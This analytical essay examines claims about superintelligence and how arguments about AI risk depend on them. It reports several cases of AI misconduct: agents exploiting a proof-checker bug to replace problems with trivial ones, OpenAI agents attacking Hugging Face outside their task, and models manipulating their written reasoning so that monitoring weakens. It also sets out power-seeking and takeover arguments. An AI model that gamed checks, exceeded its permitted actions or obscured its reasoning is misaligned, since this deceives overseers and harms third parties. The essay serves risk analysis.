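AlphaZero is a small but complete example of self-improvement, although its design stayed fixed. Its network suggested promising moves, a search explored them and found better ones, and the network then learned from the search. Better suggestions made the next search more effective. This loop made AlphaZero better than every human player, but Genewein and colleagues also cite it as an example of such loops leveling off. Like the first two rows of the table, it shows that clear superiority is possible despite diminishing returns.

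A self-improving system also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, while some protested and tried to alert the organisers. A system trained on that checker's results would get better at cheating rather than at mathematics. Genewein and colleagues expect this problem to get worse above the human level, where people can no longer compare a machine's answers with their own.

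### Fields where machines already lead

Good thought in 1965 that machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Results in mathematics now make that division harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026 besides OpenAI's reported proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations. OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in the computer-checkable language Lean. AI systems also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic problems have no fast solution, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be.

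Some of these results may turn out to be wrong. Even a proof in Lean establishes only the statement someone entered, so people still have to check that it is the statement they meant. If the main results hold up, machines have solved some problems that no mathematician had solved. That would not necessarily make them better at the rest of a mathematician's work, such as choosing which questions are worth asking.

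Machines' clearest advantage in software is speed. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, a rate of over 35,000 lines a day. In another project, OpenAI's systems found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could let a user with limited rights take over a computer. The systems confirmed the flaws and drafted repairs without human help. A large enough team of programmers could presumably have done both jobs, so these results are better evidence of superiority in speed and number than in quality.

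### Why a lead in one field may not spread

Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check. A proof checker finds an invalid step in seconds, and a programmer can run the old and new versions of a program to see whether they do the same thing. A machine can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from every failure.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) uses research on human experts to explain why such feedback matters. The psychologist James Shanteau found that chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters become very good with experience, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers often do not. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded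 that people develop trustworthy intuition only in fields that have stable patterns and offer enough practice with quick, clear feedback.

The same conditions apply to machines that learn from experience. Where patterns are stable and feedback is plentiful, we should expect machines to far exceed humans. If the patterns exist but feedback takes years, as with many social policies, extra speed helps much less. If there is no pattern to find, neither machines nor people can be superior. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because history can depend on chance events such as whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male or female.

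Poor human performance doesn't always mean that a task is impossible. In a later forecasting contest that Tetlock helped to run, a small group of "superforecasters" beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. Their error score was 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for other participants, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect forecasts get 0. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Much better than ordinary performance was therefore possible in a field that had looked hopeless, and machines may be able to improve on it further.

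Some kinds of creativity are also missing from the list of machine successes. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style or theory, and creating a new way of thinking. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI has mostly done the first two. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in 2025 suggested testing whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. He said that AI at the time clearly could not. Art is even harder to judge, because its value depends on audiences and critics whose tastes keep changing.

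The fields where machines lead are the ones where researchers found it easiest to train and test them. These fields are not a random sample of what humans do, so success there gives only limited support for predictions about other fields.

### Organisations and physical limits

Nobody can test directly whether a machine meets Genewein and colleagues' bar, since that would take tens of thousands of experts and ten years for each task. Famous unsolved problems provide a rough substitute, because whole research communities have already tried them. If the Navier-Stokes proof is correct, OpenAI's system solved a problem that mathematicians in the field had not. This is the best evidence so far of a machine outperforming a large group of experts. But those mathematicians were not a coordinated team, and most spent their time on other things. A company may also attempt many problems and announce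 only its successes. At most, the proof shows that a machine beat a community on one problem, whereas the bar requires this across virtually all fields.

Existing evidence falls far short of showing that machines will come close to the physical limits of intelligence. The argument that they will is that physics seems to allow much more intelligence than brains achieve. This shows that there is room for improvement, but not that anyone will find a way to use it. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to bring one about. Genewein and colleagues list accidents, public opposition and regulation among the things that could slow progress.

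Even a machine at the limit could not do everything. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information always takes some energy. An experiment on a living organism takes as long as the organism takes to respond, unless an accurate simulation can replace it. No machine could play provably perfect chess, because there are too many positions to search.

These limits are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do in practice. Chess programs play superbly without playing perfectly, and good shortcuts may exist for many other problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Genewein and colleagues therefore decline to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a complete human brain. They suspect that for many problems, the only way to find out how well a shortcut works is to discover it and try it.

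## What each claim contributes to arguments about AI risk

Warnings about advanced AI often describe an alien mind that is cleverer than any human, but few of the arguments behind these warnings depend on every part of that description. Some apply to machines that are good at only one task, and others would apply even if machines thought exactly as we do. An objection to one argument may therefore not apply to the others.

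Five arguments are especially common: people may be unable to judge a system's work, they may be unable to follow its reasoning, its goals may differ from ours, it may take people's jobs, and it may become too powerful for anyone to stop.

### Judging the work and reading the reasoning

A company that uses AI to write software needs somebody to check the code. If the system is much better at programming than the reviewer, she may approve code with a flaw she cannot see. This argument assumes only that the system is better than one reviewer at one task. The system doesn't have to be general or think differently from people, and patients have the same difficulty judging human surgeons.

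Superiority in speed alone may be enough to keep people from checking a machine's work. The AI systems that translated the program Bun produced over 35,000 lines of code a day. A programmer who carefully read 500 lines an hour would get through 4,000 in an eight-hour day, so about nine programmers would have to read full time to keep up, even if each was as good a programmer as the machine. But anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, however brilliant the solver was, so the argument also needs the premise that checking the work is not much easier than doing it.

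Another way to check a system is to look at how it reached its answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's main method for doing this. Reasoning models write out their working in words before they answer. OpenAI trains them on the results but tries not to reward or punish the working, so that they have no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there.

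Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their written reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. The last two are improvements in ability, so a model can become harder to monitor without becoming more alien.

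Human brains are also unreadable, but people can often guess what someone else is thinking by imagining themselves in her position. A difference in inner workings makes such guesses unreliable. In the extreme case, a model might use what Pierucci and colleagues call xeno-representations, so that people could locate part of its reasoning but not put it into words. The argument from unreadable reasoning therefore relies mainly on the difference claim. It doesn't need the superiority claim, since a weak system can also be hard to read.

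### The orthogonality thesis

The argument about goals usually starts from the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and goals are the axes of a graph, there is a possible agent at nearly every point, including a highly intelligent one that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

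The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a machine could know everything about human suffering and not care. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

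Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis does not depend on any of the three claims. People with the same kind of brain and similar abilities want opposite things, so goals can differ without any difference in kind or degree. Someone who thinks generally intelligent machines are impossible can still accept the thesis as a statement about what such machines would be like.

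Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that the orthogonality thesis can support the usual argument that AI might wipe out humanity. The argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about superintelligence, it means general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A person brought up to value only paperclips could come to see this as a mistake, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may never become dangerous, just as a chess program has no information about the world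 beyond the board.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a superintelligence that wants paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine then changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

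This reply shows that reflection need not lead to better goals. But it assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal and judges everything else by that goal. Häggström admits that humans may not have final goals, and a machine that learned from human writing might not either. He also leaves some questions about objective moral truth unsettled. Bostrom responds to these by arguing that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty one needs to understand moral truths.

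*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are not separate in evolved organisms, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. The objection gives reason to doubt that evolution would produce a mind with arbitrary goals, but Bostrom's thesis also covers minds that did not evolve. Evolved values also need not be kind, as a wolf's values do not include the welfare of sheep.

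The words "in principle" are a more serious limitation. The EA Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people defend the modest claim that hostile goals are possible, then argue as if they had shown such goals are likely. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

Showing that a machine's goals will probably conflict with ours requires evidence about how developers train machines. Pachocki offers some from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not try to manipulate people into helping them, but they took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. The incident shows that training can instil one value and fail to instil another, but not that the agents had a hostile final goal.

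### Jobs

A machine can replace a worker if it does acceptable work for less money. It doesn't have to be better than the worker, since many companies would accept a slightly worse translation at a hundredth of the price. It also doesn't have to think differently, or even be general. Bostrom mentions the Luddites, handloom weavers who expected mechanised looms to make their skills obsolete.

In the more worrying version of the argument, displaced workers cannot find other jobs because machines have the general ability to do those too. This version depends on the possibility claim and on the machines being cheap. Capable machines are not always cheap. Even GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run on ARC-AGI-3 cost several times as much per game as a human tester.

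Employers also have to adopt the machines. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% for the hours in which it was used. These figures will go out of date quickly, but they show that many people can be using a technology long before it does much of their work.

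### Decisive power

The argument that AI could gain decisive power needs more premises than the other four arguments. The machine must be superior to people in the abilities that matter in a conflict, it must have a reason to seek power, and its intelligence must be enough to gain that power.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Even a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32. A goal that sounds harmless could therefore bring a machine into conflict with people, who might switch it off or who control things it could use.

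Bostrom points out limits to these examples. The machine with 32 paperclips keeps checking only if doing so has no downside that matters to its goals. Expansion may not be worth the effort for a machine that has no easy way to get more resources, or that has rivals as strong as itself. His most dramatic cases involve a superintelligence with no serious rivals, so they assume much of the power that the argument is supposed to explain.

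*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the claim that power is a convergent goal to mean that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power by default, provided that they are good at choosing means to their ends. It notes that Gallow (2024) accepts that some goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of the claim establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk.

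The strength of the thesis matters because something can be useful without being worth taking by force. More money would help most people achieve their goals, but few rob banks, since robbery is risky and they care about other things. Anyone arguing that a machine would try to overpower humanity has to show that it would expect to succeed and that nothing else it wanted would outweigh the gain.

The table shows what each of the five arguments needs.

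| Argument | Which of the three claims it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot judge its work | Superiority over the reviewer at that task | Checking is not much easier than doing |
| People cannot read its reasoning | Difference in inner workings | No available tool makes the reasoning clear |
| Its goals may not be ours | None | For "probably" instead of "possibly", evidence about training |
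| It may take over jobs | None for one occupation, possibility for most of them | Low cost and willing employers |
| It may gain decisive power | Superiority in the abilities that matter in a conflict | A reason to seek power, and a link from intelligence to power |

### Kelly's five assumptions

Kelly called superhuman AI a myth in *The AI Cargo Cult* (WIRED, 2017) and listed five assumptions behind the fear that it will take over. These assumptions concern different claims.

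| Assumption | What it concerns | Kelly's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Superiority | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| We will make AI into a general intelligence like our own | Possibility, and a denial of difference | Human minds are not general, and AI will not be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Possibility, and a denial of difference | Cost will limit this, and different materials think differently |
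| Intelligence can grow without limit | Superiority of an extreme kind | Other physical quantities are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | None of the three, but a link from intelligence to results | Thinking cannot replace experiments |

Kelly partly relies on the difference claim to reject the superiority claim. He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" instead of superhuman, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly in a way no animal does. But aeroplanes also fly faster than any bird, so a difference in kind does not rule out superiority.

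He also argues that no single machine will do everything better than people, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general machine cannot outperform specialised ones. Even if both premises are true, a general machine could still outperform people, who also face trade-offs.

Kelly is right that a computer that could imitate a brain only very slowly would not be equivalent to it in practice. But he goes too far in concluding that only tissue much like ours could produce very human-like thought. A modern laptop can run games written for a 1980s console at full speed, even though its chips are quite different, because it is fast enough to make up for the extra work of imitating the console. Nobody knows whether computers will ever be fast enough to imitate a brain at full speed.

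The superiority claim can hold even if intelligence has a limit, as long as that limit is above the human level. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, but his own examples show that we are not at the maximum in everything. He says squirrels, for instance, can remember where they put several thousand acorns. In 2017 he could find no evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially. METR's time horizons, which have doubled repeatedly since 2019, are now evidence of exponential growth on one measure of performance, though not in intelligence itself.

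Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. This need for experiments applies however intelligent or strange the machine is. It would slow down a hostile machine that needed a new technology, but not one that could achieve its aims by breaking into existing computers. Kelly accepts that the risk is above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, which he thinks is worth preparing for but should not govern policy in other areas.

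### Better equipment and sameness of kind

Another argument is that machines may far outperform us, but only because they have better equipment. People who predict superintelligence point to faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge. According to this argument, these advantages only help a machine do more of what minds already do. In one version, there can be only eight basic ways for a mind to deal with limited resources and incomplete or conflicting information. Better equipment would then make a machine faster and broader, but its intelligence would be of the same kind as ours.

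The argument is correct that speed and memory alone are not evidence of wider conceptual reach. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that greatly outperformed people in virtually every field would qualify, whatever the reason for its advantage.

A short list of basic operations also sets no useful limit on a machine's performance. Engineers can build any digital logic circuit from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, but some of those circuits can do far more than others. And a machine's plan could work even if it was too complicated for anyone to understand.

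It is wrong to infer that AI is safe because it would not differ in kind from human intelligence. An automated trading system with an ordinary programming mistake could bankrupt a company before anyone noticed, without being cleverer than its owners.

Suppose every machine mind were an ordinary human mind running on a computer. A company could run 10,000 copies of its best engineer at 100 times human speed and get a million years of work from them every year. It could do the same with the best person it could find in every other field, and the copies could coordinate much more closely than employees do. Large gaps in power have appeared before without any change in human brains. In the nineteenth century, industrialised countries conquered much of the world, although their people were no more intelligent by nature than the people they defeated.

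Sameness of kind would still reduce one of the five risks. If machines worked as we do, people could predict them better, and the argument from unreadable reasoning would be much weaker. The universality argument is less reassuring, even if it succeeds, because it allows a machine to be enormously faster than us and to work quite differently.

### Two opposite views of superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would end up with strange goals that nobody chose. It would try to take resources that people need to live, and it would win the resulting conflict.

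The strangeness of such a machine supports only the claim about goals. The prediction that humanity would lose depends on the machine's superiority. The argument is most convincing as a conditional: if a machine is vastly better than us at everything that matters in a conflict, and its goals leave no room for us, we will probably not survive. The title's certainty also requires that current methods would almost never produce goals compatible with human survival. The orthogonality thesis cannot show this, because it only covers which goals are possible.

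Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "a separate species" that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. This description combines difference with superiority, and rejecting the claim of difference would not refute the claim of superiority. Their distinction between intelligence and power is a better reason for doubt. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have far more power than their prehistoric ancestors because they have better tools and more knowledge, although human brains have changed little. If power comes from tools and knowledge, a more intelligent machine will not automatically be more powerful, and people can limit its power by limiting what it can access.

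The same history also gives a reason for concern. If power comes mostly from technology, a machine could become powerful by obtaining or developing the right technology, even if its mind were no deeper than ours. Pachocki expects AI agents to be able to get into all but the most secure computer systems, so they might gain access that nobody meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation, and the description could be correct even if the prediction was wrong.

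### Pachocki's "alien mind"

Pachocki emphasises that developers grow AI by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system that nobody fully understands. He considers its intelligence "not directly comparable" to ours. He argues that it only has to surpass enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous. On this account, a machine could be dangerous without being superior overall.

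But he also writes of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and ends with a warning about "an alien intellect exceeding our own". If two intelligences are not comparable, neither can simply exceed the other. His statements are consistent if "exceeding" means better at many of the tasks that matter.

He also argues that we cannot assume machines will hold human principles, because their intelligence comes from a different process. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on that difference, since people all come from the same process and still disagree about principles. The difference does weaken one reason for optimism, that minds with similar origins often care about similar things. His expectation that AI will improve itself is harder to assess, because he bases it on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

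"An alien intellect exceeding our own" fits several claims into six words. A version that separated them might read:

GPT-6 Astra can solve unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people, though researchers disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence. Some machines differ from us in the mistakes they make. The image model SigLIP, for example, names silhouettes more accurately than people do but tends to fail on different ones. Machines are superior to us in some fields, such as chess, where engines beat every human player, but nobody has shown that any machine outperforms people in virtually every field. Whether a machine shares our goals is a separate question. The attack on Hugging Face shows that training does not always make AI agents behave as their developers intend.
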